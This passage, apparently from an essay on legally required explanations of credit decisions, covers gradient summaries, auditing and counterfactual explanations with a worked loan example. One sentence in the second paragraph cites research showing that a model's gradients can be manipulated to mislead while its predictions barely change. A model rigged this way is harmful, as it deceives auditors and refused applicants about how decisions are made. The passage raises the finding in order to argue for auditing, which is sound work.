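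Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions could be appropriate under the Act. They consider such an explanation uninformative unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays similar for nearby inputs. Their argument is mathematical, and a court may use a different standard. An explanation that meets their definition of informative could be useless to a layperson, and someone might be able to contest a decision using one that doesn't. Still, it is reasonable for any legal duty to explain to require, as they do, that an explanation depend on the actual model and case and that there be some way to verify or contest it.

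Gradient summaries meet that demand only with additional information. A summary by region could help the lender's staff use the model properly if it came with the step sizes, the population tested and the rate of agreement on held-out cases. A refused applicant cannot run the model to check any of this, so an auditor with access would have to. The auditor also has to check the classifier's behaviour directly, because a developer can make a model's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). The final text also needs checking, because the audited loan narrative contained reversed directions.

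Gradients also cannot show an applicant what would have changed the decision, because they leave out the threshold. Günther and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counterfactual explanation that can. The first names a similar applicant whom the lender accepted, which is uninformative for complex models because it reveals the decision at only one other point. The second names the nearest accepted case, which is informative even for complex models because every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant. Most programs search for a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest.

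The proof is easy in the credit model, where the boundary at a threshold of 0.5 is the line u = 0, one unit from the applicant at (1, 1). If one unit of debt burden again stands for €10,000, the lender could write: "We refused your application because the model's predicted risk was above our limit of 50%. The model would have accepted you if your debt had been more than €10,000 lower and your other details had stayed the same. Changing only the number of credit lines would not have changed the decision."
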